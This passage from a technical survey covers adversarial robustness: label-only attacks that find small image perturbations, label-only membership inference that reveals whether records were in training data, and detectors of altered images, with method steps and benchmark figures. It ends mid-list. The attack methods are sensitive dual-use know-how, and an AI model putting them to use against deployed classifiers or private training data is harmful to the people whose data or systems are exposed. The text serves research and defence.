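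A gradient can also be close to zero at an image near the boundary. Defensive distillation, a training method once proposed as a defence, has this effect. During training, the network divides its scores by a constant T before converting them to probabilities. It omits the division afterwards, so the scores it converts are T times too large, nearly all probabilities become 0 or 1, and the gradient of the loss vanishes. Brendel and colleagues recount that the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent, then returned to nearly 100 per cent once attackers took gradients of the scores instead. DeepFool's quotient avoids the problem if it is calculated from the scores, because T multiplies both the gap and its gradient and so cancels.

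A search that uses no gradients can test whether gradient attacks fail because the boundary is far away. Using labels alone, Brendel and colleagues found adversarial perturbations for distilled networks that were 1.1 times as long as those for ordinary networks on MNIST and 1.5 times as long on CIFAR-10. Distillation had moved the boundary a little, but far less than the failure of the gradient attacks suggested.

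### Labels are informative only near the boundary

Suppose a tester who sees only labels perturbs the original image at random. In 3,072 dimensions, a step of length 10r changes the label with probability 1.4 in 100 million. The tester can therefore predict the label without running the model, and seeing it provides only about 0.4 millionths of a bit of information about the direction of the normal.

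From a point on a flat boundary, a random step of any length has an even chance of landing on either side. The label after each such step therefore gives one bit of information, as much as about 2.5 million labels from random steps of length 10r starting at the original image. This is why label-only methods begin by finding any image that the network misclassifies, even one that looks very different from the original, and then move along the boundary towards the original.

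The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced, was the first such method to work on large photographs. It starts from an image of pure random noise that the network assigns to another class. Each round has two moves:

1. Take a random sideways step that leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and check that the network still gives a wrong answer.
2. If it does, take a small step towards the original and check again. If either check fails, go back and draw another sideways step.

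The method adjusts its own step lengths. If the boundary is effectively flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should still give a wrong answer. The method shortens the sideways steps when far fewer than half do, and lengthens them when about half or more do. It stops when even very small steps towards the original all fail.

The table compares the median lengths of the perturbations found by four methods, scaled so that DeepFool's is 1. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a slower gradient method that uses an optimiser and several starting points.

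| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| DeepFool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

With labels alone, the Boundary Attack found perturbations whose length was within about a quarter of DeepFool's on every network, but it needed far more runs of the network. On ResNet-50, DeepFool needed about 7 runs and 37 gradient calculations per image, Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each, and the Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million runs. Most of those 1.2 million runs went into the last small improvements, after the perturbation was already almost invisible.

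### Estimating the normal from a hundred labels

The Boundary Attack uses each label only to accept or reject one step. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, combined the labels, including those from rejected steps, into an estimate of the boundary's normal. Each round of their method has three parts:

1. Search the line between the current misclassified image and the original by repeated halving, until the current point is very close to the boundary.
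2. Take many tiny random steps from that point, record on which side each one lands, and estimate the normal from the labels.
3. Step along the estimated normal, further into the region of wrong answers, and begin again.

The estimate is an average of directions, with the sign reversed for each one that leads back to the original answer instead of to a wrong one. Every direction in the average therefore points to the side of wrong answers.

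We can calculate how close this average comes to the normal by assuming that the current point lies exactly on a flat boundary. We choose axes so that the first runs along the normal, towards the wrong answers. We then draw N directions, each with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and add them up with their signs.

After the sign correction, the first coordinate of every direction is positive. Its average is the mean absolute value of a standard normal number, √(2/π), or 0.798, so the sum has length about 0.798N along the normal. The label depends only on the first coordinate, so in the other d − 1 coordinates the signs are as good as random and the contributions largely cancel. The sum in each of them has standard deviation √N, and together they have length about √(N(d − 1)). Dividing the part along the normal by the total length gives

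cos θ ≈ 1 / √(1 + π(d − 1)/(2N)).

With d = 3,072 and N = 100, the sum has length 79.8 along the normal and 554 perpendicular to it, so the cosine of the angle between the sum and the normal is 0.14. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) gives a more general formula that also covers models with noisy labels.

A cosine of 0.14 is about eight times the 0.018 typical of a single random direction. The best of the 100 directions would typically have a cosine of only 0.045. Drawing a single random direction as good as the average would take about 10^15 tries, and the tester would have no way to recognise it.

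While N is much smaller than d, the cosine grows as √N, so doubling it takes four times as many labels. A cosine of 0.5 takes about 1,600 labels, and 0.9 takes about 21,000. Higher dimensions require more labels. For an ImageNet photograph of 150,528 numbers, 100 labels give a cosine of only 0.02, and 4,900 give 0.14.

The calculation assumes that the point lies on the boundary and that the boundary is flat over the length of the tiny steps. Chen and colleagues proved that the direction of the expected estimate approaches the true normal as the steps get shorter. They set the step length in proportion to 1/d, so in 3,072 dimensions each step is about 1/3,072 of the current distance to the original. Typically, only about 1/√d of a step's length runs along the normal. The starting point's distance from the boundary must therefore be at most about 1/d^(3/2) of its distance from the original,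 or nearly all the labels will be the same. Repeated halving gets the point that close in about 18 queries.

### Why a rough estimate is enough

A direction with a cosine of 0.14 is 82 degrees away from the normal, but a long step along it still makes rapid progress. Suppose the boundary is flat and the search first meets it at 55r, which is typical of a random direction in 3,072 dimensions. In the first round, HopSkipJump takes a step as long as the current distance, 55r. This moves the point about 7.9r further along the normal, from r to 8.9r, and lengthens the sideways part of the perturbation to 78r. The next halving search moves the point straight back towards the original until it meets the boundary again, at r along the normal. This shrinks the whole perturbation by a factor of 8.9, so the sideways part falls to about 8.8r.

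One round of about 140 queries therefore cuts the distance from 55r to about 9r. In later rounds, the method takes shorter steps and increases the number of labels in proportion to the square root of the round number. The same calculation gives a distance of 5.3r after two rounds, 2.8r after five and 1.8r after ten, by which point the method has used about 2,400 queries in total. Independent random steps of length 10r would need about 200 million queries to be likely to cross the boundary even once.

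Real boundaries are curved, so the search can settle at a point that isn't the nearest one. Chen and colleagues proved that, even with exact gradients, their procedure converges to a stationary point, where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. A curved boundary can have many such points. When Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on the same image, it ended at two clearly different perturbations. Their lengths were similar, so either gave a usable estimate of the distance to the boundary, but there may be a shorter perturbation that none of the runs found.

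### Drawing directions where the normal is likely to lie

The formula for the cosine also shows how prior knowledge saves queries. If a tester draws directions only from a k-dimensional subspace that holds a share q of the normal's squared length, the tester can estimate only the part of the normal inside that subspace. For small N, the cosine with the whole normal is then multiplied by √(qd/k). A subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions and a quarter of the squared length doubles the cosine for the same number of labels. If q is smaller than k/d, the restriction makes the estimate worse.

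Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, applied this idea to the sideways steps of the Boundary Attack. They tried three sources of prior knowledge:

- **Smooth patterns.** They replaced independent noise in each pixel with Perlin noise, a cloud-like texture from computer graphics, on the hypothesis that adversarial directions are more common among low-frequency patterns.
- **A mask.** They took larger steps in parts of the picture where the current image differed most from the original, since the search must change those parts anyway.
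- **A substitute network.** They tilted the random steps towards the gradient of another network, to which they had full access.

The test was targeted, which is harder because the network must give one particular wrong answer. It used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an Inception-v3 network. A perturbation counted as a success if its length was below 25.89, which is the length of a change of 0.05 in every colour value.

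| Source of directions | Success within 1,000 queries | Success within 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased Boundary Attack | 3% | 33% |
| Substitute gradient | 6% | 38% |
| Mask | 4% | 44% |
| Smooth patterns | 8% | 57% |
| Smooth patterns and mask | 9% | 80% |
| All three | 10% | 85% |

Smooth patterns helped most, and they require no knowledge of the network. The substitute gradient added little. A misleading substitute gradient slows the search but does not stop it, because the steps remain partly random. Projected gradient descent on substitute networks alone succeeded for 7 per cent of images within 500 queries and for only 9 per cent within 15,000, because extra queries can't correct a direction computed entirely from the substitutes.

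### Comparing two directions without measuring either

Many later methods limit the largest change to any single colour value instead of the Euclidean length. Under this limit, the best perturbations tend to change every value by the full permitted amount, so the search only has to choose a plus or minus sign for each value. RayS, a method from 2020, starts with plus signs everywhere. It reverses the signs in one half of the image, then the other half, then in quarters, eighths and so on, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. It measures the distance to the boundary along each new direction by binary search, which takes about ten queries.

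Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, observed that the search depends only on which of two directions is better. Their method tests both at the same perturbation size. If only one changes the answer, that direction has the closer boundary and the comparison ends. If both change it, the method tries a smaller size, and if neither does, a larger one. When the test size is the median of the likely boundary distances, each direction has a 50% chance of crossing the boundary, so exactly one crosses half the time. The comparison then takes two attempts on average, or four queries. This assumes that the two distances are independent, which is not exactly true, but the measured averages on six networks were between 3.4 and 3.9 queries.

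On 1,000 ImageNet photographs per network, with changes of at most 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, this version of ADBA changed the answer for at least 99.3 per cent of images on each of the six networks. It needed an average of 198 to 686 queries, depending on the network, while RayS needed 470 to 1,244 and succeeded almost as often. The reduction is smaller than the drop from ten queries to four would lead one to expect, partly because each rough comparison improves the direction less and the search needs more of them.

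### Hard-label search in 2026

Researchers call a label-only method "hard-label" when the model returns only its top answer. Two papers from 2026 improve how the search starts, which earlier methods had mostly left to chance. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the boundary of a ResNet-50 is in various starting directions. With Gaussian noise as the direction, the largest colour change needed to reach the boundary averaged 0.36, about seven times the usual limit of 0.05. The average for ADBA's uniform starting direction was almost the same, at 0.35.

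The paper's method, DPAttack, reached the boundary at 0.08 on average. It first measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies within the image, draws random noise with the same proportions and keeps only the sign of each value. These steps need no queries. It then reverses the signs of whole patches of this pattern at a time, which reduces roughly 150,000 separate choices to between 6,000 and 20,000.

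The rationale is that networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. The evidence is mixed. In a vision transformer, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and higher for colour. In the ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for colour but only 0.03 for brightness, although the starting direction worked well on that network too.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on the same ResNet-50, with 200 ImageNet images and a limit of 0.05. Any wrong answer counted as a success.

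| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only 200 images, differences of a few percentage points mean little, and HopSkipJump's rate falls slightly between 3,000 and 5,000 queries. The gaps at 50 and 100 queries are much too large to be this kind of noise, and they narrow as the budget grows, as one would expect if the main gain comes from the starting point. On CLIP, a large network trained on images and text, tested with ObjectNet photographs of household objects in unusual positions, DPAttack reached 39.5 per cent within 50 queries and ADBA reached 7.5 per cent. Within 1,000 queries, the rates were 78.5 and 61 per cent.

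A poor starting direction is a bigger problem in a targeted search, because it may never reach the required class. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GuidedRay* with 5,000 images per dataset. They took the signs of the difference between the original image and another image, and followed that direction across the whole permitted range of colours. When the other image belonged to an unrelated class, the direction reached the target class for 21 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, 3.6 per cent of CIFAR-100 images (the same kind of photograph, in 100 classes) and 0.5 per cent of ImageNet images. When it belonged to the target class, the rates were 39, 12 and 10 per cent. Even these rates are low because keeping only the signs discards the size of each difference, so the line no longer passes through the other image.

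GuidedRay therefore rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to an image of the target class, tests each resulting direction with one query, and passes the first that succeeds to RayS for refinement. Varying the directions helped on CIFAR-10, where 98 per cent of the most varied sets of 200 candidates contained at least one that reached the target, compared with 73 per cent of sets with very similar directions. The table shows targeted success within 5,000 queries for 1,000 images per dataset. Bounce is another method that estimates the normal from labels.

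| | CIFAR-10, limit 0.03 | CIFAR-100, limit 0.03 | ImageNet, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is four times the limit in the tests of ADBA and DPAttack, and a change that large in every value is easy to see. GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4 per cent when it had 30 images of the target class to start from instead of one, so the starting direction had still been limiting many of the searches.

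All these methods do much worse on adversarially trained networks. GuidedRay succeeded for 5.7 per cent of images on two defended CIFAR-10 networks, and none of the four competing methods exceeded 1.3 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' untargeted tests, DPAttack reached about 21 per cent on a defended CIFAR-10 network within 1,000 queries. This is probably partly because the boundary is further away, as Paiton and colleagues found for their adversarially trained networks. A low success rate alone doesn't show that the boundary is further away, because misleading labels also make a search fail.

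### Models that answer at random

Some models add random noise to their calculations, so the same image can receive different labels on different runs. Even slight noise disrupts label-only search. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on MNIST and replaced some of the labels with random wrong ones. Replacing 5 per cent of the labels raised the median perturbation size from 0.006 to 0.022, and replacing 10 per cent raised it to 0.036.

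Wrong answers probably do most of their damage in the halving search. For MNIST the search takes about 15 queries, and if each answer is wrong with probability 0.05, more than half of all searches contain at least one wrong answer. After an early mistake, the search continues in the wrong half of the line and never returns to the correct one. Wrong answers affect the estimate of the normal much less. If 5 per cent of signs are wrong, each direction contributes on average 0.9 times as much along the normal, and using 23 per cent more directions compensates.

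PopSkipJump replaces the halving search with one that allows for wrong answers. It keeps a probability estimate of where the boundary lies and how noisy the labels are, and chooses each query to reduce the uncertainty most. It then uses the estimated noise level to decide how many directions to draw. On MNIST, its perturbations had a median size of 0.006 at both noise levels, and it used about 35 per cent more queries than HopSkipJump. Making each HopSkipJump query three times and taking a majority vote took more queries and produced larger perturbations, with a median size of 0.013 at the higher noise level.

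Gradients become unreliable in the same way. The usual remedy is to average the loss over several runs before each step, as *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) describes for projected gradient descent. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) tried this on RobustNet, a network that adds noise before every convolutional layer. Averaging over ten runs lowered its accuracy under attack by about 10 per cent more than the ordinary method did, and further runs made little difference. The Boundary Attack failed on RobustNet because the boundary it was following changed from one query to the next.

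That failure is weak evidence of how far RobustNet's boundary is from its images. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues applied PopSkipJump to several other randomised defences, it did as well as HopSkipJump did on the same networks without the defence. The noise in those defences had kept the earlier methods from finding the boundary but had hardly moved it.

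## Telling whether an example was in the training data

Membership inference means deciding, from a model's answers, whether a particular example was in its training data. If a hospital trains a model on records of cancer patients to predict how they will respond to a drug, evidence that a patient's record was in the training data reveals that the patient has cancer, even though the model's prediction for that patient doesn't. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and shows that a tester can infer membership from labels alone by estimating how far an example lies from the decision boundary.

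Here, the distance to the decision boundary is only evidence of whether an example was in the training data. The tester can use a rough estimate of it and doesn't need the perturbation itself, so random noise works much better for this than for finding small changes that alter an answer.

### Why training examples tend to lie farther from the boundary

Training adjusts a model until it answers its training examples correctly and with high confidence. An overfitted model fits those examples so closely that it is much more confident about them than about new ones. Earlier membership tests classified examples as members of the training set if the model gave them high confidence scores.

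Choquette-Choo and colleagues connect confidence to distance through logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. It calculates t = w·x + b and converts t into a confidence c = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The boundary is where t = 0 and c = ½. Solving for t and dividing by the length of w gives the distance from an example to the boundary:

r = ln(c/(1 − c)) / ‖w‖.

A confidence of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of 2.2 and a confidence of 0.99 to log-odds of 4.6, so the second example is about twice as far from the boundary as the first. Since ‖w‖ is the same for every example, ranking examples by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. A tester who can measure distance therefore does just as well without seeing the confidence scores.

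A neural network's gradient varies across its input space, so two images with equal confidence can be at different distances from the boundary. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected confidence to track distance roughly, because networks are close to linear near the data. Li and Zhang (2020), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, measured the distances with HopSkipJump, the label-only search that estimates the boundary's normal. For one heavily overfitted CIFAR-10 network, the average measured distance was 1.08 for training images and 0.11 for other images.

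Li and Zhang also computed a radius from the network's answers under Gaussian noise. The average radius was larger for members than for non-members in 23 of 24 networks, though often only slightly. In the remaining network, which was trained on faces, it was smaller for members. Li and Zhang treat this radius as a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. But when the boundary's shape is unknown, random samples that fail to cross it cannot establish such a bound, so it is safer to treat the radius as a measure of how well the network's answers survive noise.

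### Two estimates and a threshold

Choquette-Choo and colleagues use the model's predicted labels to estimate an example's distance to the decision boundary in two ways. In the noise test, the tester makes many copies of the example, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and counts how many the model still classifies correctly. In the search test, the tester runs HopSkipJump and measures the length of the perturbation it finds. If the model misclassifies the original example, the example's distance counts as zero.

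The tester needs a threshold to decide from an example's distance whether it was in the training data. Testers usually find one by training a separate "shadow" model on similar data. Because they know which examples went into the shadow model, they can try different thresholds and noise levels on it, keep the ones that best separate members from non-members, and apply them to the target. This assumes that the tester has suitable data and, in these experiments, knows the target's architecture. Li and Zhang avoid the shadow model by generating 100 images of random pixels, which are certain to be non-members, and setting the threshold from their distances.

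A much simpler test calls every misclassified example a non-member and every other example a member. If half the examples are members, its accuracy is

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2.

This baseline takes one query per example, so a distance test is worthwhile only if it is more accurate. The table shows the accuracy that Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Purchase, Texas, Location and Adult are datasets of shopping, hospital, location and census records, respectively.

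| Dataset | Training examples | Misclassification baseline | Confidence scores | Label-only distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 30,000 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% (search) |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 53.2% | 55.7% | 57.8% (search) |
| Purchase | 10,000 | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% (noise) |
| Texas | 10,000 | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% (noise) |
| Location | 1,600 | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% (noise) |
| Adult | 10,000 | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% (noise) |

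The label-only tests are nearly as accurate as tests that use confidence scores, and slightly more accurate on MNIST and Purchase. On CIFAR-100, though, most of the 88 per cent comes from the baseline, which reached 83.5 per cent because the network was 67 percentage points more accurate on its training images than on new ones. About 2,500 queries per image reduced the error rate from 16.5 to 12 per cent. Noise improved on the baseline by 20 points on Purchase, using 10,000 queries per record, but gave no improvement on Adult.

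Distance tests also work when a defence hides the confidence scores. One such defence, MemGuard, alters the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. On Purchase, it reduced the confidence test's accuracy to 50 per cent, while the noise test's stayed at 87.4 per cent.

### When noise beats search

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared random noise with HopSkipJump, a directed search, on CIFAR-10 networks trained on 2,500 images. Below 300 queries per image, noise gave better results than their other label-only tests. With more queries, HopSkipJump did better than noise, and at about 2,500 queries it matched a white-box estimate from the Carlini–Wagner attack.

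HopSkipJump does badly at first because its early perturbations are still far too long, and their length depends heavily on where the search started. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries*, give an example in normalised units. After 500 queries, a training image appeared closer to the boundary than a non-member, at 0.43 against 0.57. After 1,000 queries, the training image appeared farther away, at 0.49 against 0.11.

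Li and Zhang are more optimistic about attacks with small query budgets, and argue that limiting queries would be a poor defence. In one of the results they base this on, HopSkipJump reached an AUC of 0.823 on a CIFAR-10 network with only 131 queries per image. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. But the misclassification baseline scored 0.815 on the same network with a single query, so HopSkipJump's 130 extra queries raised the AUC by only 0.008.

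### Why a crude measurement is enough

For a flat boundary, Gaussian noise changes the answer with probability p = Φ(−r/σ). At any fixed σ, p falls as r grows, so a tester can rank examples by boundary distance using their accuracy under noise, without finding the nearest boundary point or calculating r.

The noise level must still suit the distances. Suppose one image is at distance r and another at 1.5r, and the tester makes 300 noisy copies of each. The flat-boundary formula gives these expected numbers of wrong answers:

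| Noise level σ | Image at distance r | Image at distance 1.5r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2r | 0 | 0 |
| r | 48 | 20 |
| 20r | 144 | 141 |

With weak noise, both images look perfectly stable. With very strong noise, each copy is almost equally likely to land on either side, and the expected difference of three is much smaller than the chance variation of about 12. At the intermediate level σ = r, the difference of 28 is 3.6 times the chance variation, so 300 queries are almost always enough to rank the two images correctly. Tuning σ on the shadow model finds this useful range.

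Noise at σ = r may make an image very grainy, but that doesn't matter in a membership test, which uses the noisy copies only to compare one image with another.

Similar distances are harder to rank. If two examples are at distances r and 1.05r from the boundary, 300 noisy copies of each rank them correctly only about two times in three. The tester would need about 7,400 copies of each to make the expected difference twice the chance variation. This helps explain why search does better at larger budgets, since HopSkipJump uses each label to improve its next query, while the noise test only averages the labels.

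Real boundaries are not flat, so accuracy under noise also depends on the boundary's shape in directions far from the nearest point. Two images with the same r can therefore have different accuracy. This matters little for a membership test if training makes both r and accuracy under noise larger for members. The Gaussian formula also doesn't apply directly to binary records, so Choquette-Choo and colleagues flip each value with a small probability, which they tune on the shadow model as they do σ.

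### Searches that stop at the wrong class

HopSkipJump can miss the shortest distance to the boundary even with many queries. An untargeted search accepts any wrong class, and its random starting point determines which one it reaches first. If "dog" is the nearest wrong class but the search starts in "truck", it may follow the boundary with "truck" and never find the closer boundary with "dog".

Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, ran the search ten times on each of 200 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10 and 200 from CIFAR-100. The distance varied across runs by more than a tenth of its mean for 64 of the CIFAR-10 images and 118 of the CIFAR-100 images. It was stable for 92 of the 93 CIFAR-10 images whose ten runs all ended in the same class.

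According to the paper's abstract, untargeted search misses the best distance for more than half of the images. The direct count is slightly lower, with 93 of 200 images having a distance more than 10 per cent above the shortest that any method found.

Xu's remedy starts one search from an image of each wrong class. After a few rounds it drops the classes whose distances are shrinking slowly, and repeats this until one class remains. The distance it found was within 10 per cent of the shortest for 199 of the 200 images, and it used far fewer queries than running every search to the end.

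Better distances raised the membership test's AUC only slightly, from 0.629 to 0.638 on correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. The AUC rose to 0.715 when Xu also subtracted the average distance of four copies of the image, each shifted by one pixel. An easily recognised image is far from the boundary whether or not the network trained on it. Its shifted copies are also far from the boundary, so subtracting their average distance removes some of this effect.

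### Results at low false-positive rates

A test can have good average accuracy and AUC and still be weak in practice. A tester who names individual people as members needs few false accusations, so recent papers fix the false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) and report the true-positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged). At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, guessing also flags 0.1 per cent of members.

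Li and colleagues compared several label-only tests in this way on three CIFAR-10 networks. Their own method is called DHAttack.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-56 | MobileNetV2 | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.17% | 0.14% | 0.15% | 100 to 1,000 |
| HopSkipJump with a shadow threshold | 0.19% | 0.17% | 0.18% | 6,500 to 11,000 |
| DHAttack | 1.56% | 2.58% | 2.93% | 30 to 50 |

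When only 10 of 10,000 non-members are wrongly flagged, noise and search are both barely better than guessing, although their AUCs are between 0.61 and 0.73. At that error rate, HopSkipJump would correctly flag 17 to 19 of 10,000 members, while DHAttack would flag 156 to 293.

The failure comes from using one threshold for every image. Peng, Maji and colleagues (2024) show in *OSLO* that raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because some non-members are also very far from the boundary. When they set the HopSkipJump threshold so high that it flagged only 4.4 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, 39 per cent of those were still non-members.

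DHAttack instead gives each image its own baseline. The tester trains 256 shadow models without the image, then moves the image towards plain white in 30 equal steps and records how far it has moved when each shadow model's answer changes. These distances are the baseline for models that weren't trained on the image. The tester repeats the measurement on the target model, and an unusually large distance suggests that the target was trained on the image.

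The direction towards white is fixed in advance rather than random or found by a search, and the distance along it can be much longer than r. It is useful because the tester measures every model along the same line. The results still depend on how the image is changed. Moving towards black worked about as well, but shrinking the image did worse than guessing on two of the three networks. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses a similar fixed-direction distance as its label-only baseline.

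The low query count does not include preparation. Training 256 shadow models takes a lot of computing, and DHAttack also makes 20,000 one-time queries to label their training data. When Li and colleagues used a single shadow model, the true-positive rate on VGG-16 fell from 1.56 to 0.32 per cent.

OSLO, a method from Peng and colleagues, needs one query to the target model per image. The tester uses gradients from substitute models to build a perturbation just large enough to fool models that never saw the image. If the target still classifies the image correctly, the tester infers that it trained on that image. On CIFAR-100, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, OSLO found 6.7 per cent of the training images, compared with 0.3 per cent for the best earlier label-only test. The size of the perturbation has to suit each image, because with one large size for all images, the target misclassified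 nearly all of them, including those it had trained on.

### How far these results carry over

Most of these networks were small or heavily overfitted, which makes membership easy to detect. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that every test became less accurate as the training set grew. When Li and colleagues increased a MobileNetV2's training set from 10,000 to 30,000 images, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 32 to 17 percentage points, and DHAttack's true-positive rate at 0.1 per cent false positives fell from 4.0 to 0.96 per cent.

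On two traffic-sign networks with gaps of only 7 and 8 points between training and test accuracy, no method's AUC exceeded 0.573, and DHAttack found 0.16 and 0.68 per cent of members. An attack's high accuracy on an overfitted benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model that performs almost as well on new data as on its training data.

Members tend to lie farther from the boundary than non-members, but *XposedMIA* (2026) reports that the reverse is sometimes true, and uses examples of known membership to decide which side of the threshold to call "member". *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) proposes that, for classifiers that screen for unsafe content, examples near the boundary are the most informative. A comparison model is unsure about these examples, so if the target is confident, its confidence is more likely to come from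 having trained on them. This test uses confidence scores, so it doesn't show how well a label-only version would work.

The strongest tests also require reference models for comparison, which an auditor of a single deployed model may be unable to train (*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, 2026). *LoMime* (2026) reduces the number of queries to the target by training a copy on the target's labels and testing the copy instead. On Purchase, Location and Texas, its accuracy was within about one percentage point of testing the target directly, but label-only tests had already done well on these benchmarks.

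Label-only tests have been weaker on large language models, where the output is text instead of a class. In one set of comparisons in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025), three earlier label-only tests scored between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing. A test that used the model's probabilities scored between 0.79 and 0.83 on the same task, so it could detect membership where those label-only tests could not.

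## Detecting adversarially altered images

In a membership test, a large distance to the boundary suggests that an image was in the training data. Distance can also be a sign of tampering. An attacker may have altered an image before it reaches a classifier, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. A detector must accept or reject the image without seeing the original. Its detection rate is the share of altered images that it rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that it rejects.

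The results also depend on what the attacker knows. An uninformed attacker knows the classifier but not the detector, while an informed attacker knows both and can look for an image that gets past both.

### An image just past the boundary

Attacks such as DeepFool stop as soon as the answer changes, so the altered image lies just past the boundary. If the boundary is flat, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes the answer with probability Φ(−r/σ) for the original image, at distance r from the boundary, and Φ(−s/σ) for the altered image, at distance s past it. When σ = r/4, the answer changes for about 3 in 100,000 noisy copies of the original, but for 34 per cent of noisy copies of an altered image with s = r/10.

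A detector could make ten noisy copies of an image and reject it if the classifier labels any of them differently from the image itself. This would catch 98.5 per cent of these altered images and reject 0.03 per cent of the originals. Ten random queries are enough because the attacker's search has already left the image next to the decision boundary.

The attacker can defeat this test by moving the image further past the boundary. At a depth of r/2, noise changes the answer for 2.3 per cent of copies. At a depth of r, it changes the answer as often as it does for the original, whatever σ the detector uses. The whole perturbation is then 2r long instead of r. For a 3,072-number image with r = 0.23, that is a change of about two levels out of 256 in each colour value, which is still very hard to see.

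### How scores shift under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a detector that measures changes in the classifier's scores instead of counting changed labels. Suppose the classifier labels an image "dog". The detector adds random noise to the image many times and, for every other class, such as "cat", averages the change in the gap between that class's score and the dog score. It compares this average with the usual change for unaltered training images and the same pair of classes. If any class's score rises unusually far relative to the dog score, the detector rejects the image. This method requires access to the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

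For a linear classifier, the average change would be zero for every image, altered or not, because a noise vector v and its opposite −v shift the gap by equal and opposite amounts. The test therefore measures the average curvature of the scores around the image, over all directions. It does not directly measure the distance to the boundary.

The altered images in the experiments by Roth and his colleagues were not especially close to the boundary. They used projected gradient descent, which keeps altering an image after the classifier's answer has changed. On average, the answer changed 43 per cent of the way from the original to the altered image. The nearest boundary was 0.37 away from the altered images and 0.27 away from the originals, so a detector that rejected images for being too close to a boundary would have done worse than guessing.

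Adding noise to an altered image nevertheless raised the probability of the original class faster than that of any other, though not generally enough to make it the most likely class. Roth and colleagues' explanation is that the altered image lies in a narrow, cone-like region of wrong answers that extends into the region of the original class, so random steps tend to lead back towards that class.

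The table gives the detection and false-alarm rates. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 on ImageNet. The informed attacker averaged its search over 100 noisy copies to find altered images that are stable under noise.

| Network | Uninformed attacker: detected | False alarms | Informed attacker: detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
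| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers | 95.0% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers | 93.8% | 1.4% | 81.3% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.8% | not tested | |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 99.9% | 0.3% | not tested | |

The score shifts also show which class the image probably came from. Roth and colleagues trained a second classifier on these shifts. With the wide ResNet, it correctly labelled 92.7 per cent of altered images and 96.0 per cent of unaltered ones. Against the informed attacker, those figures fell to 56.0 and 91.7 per cent.

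### Combining noise with a search for the boundary

If an attacker can get past a noise test by moving deeper into the wrong class, a detector might also reject images that are too deep. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, combined the two ideas. Their detector has three measurements, and it rejects an image if any one of them is too large:

- **Change under noise.** The detector adds Gaussian noise and measures how much the classifier's probabilities change.
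- **Steps to a chosen class.** It attacks the incoming image with projected gradient descent and counts the steps until the classifier gives a particular other answer.
- **Steps to any other class.** It does the same but stops at the first change of answer.

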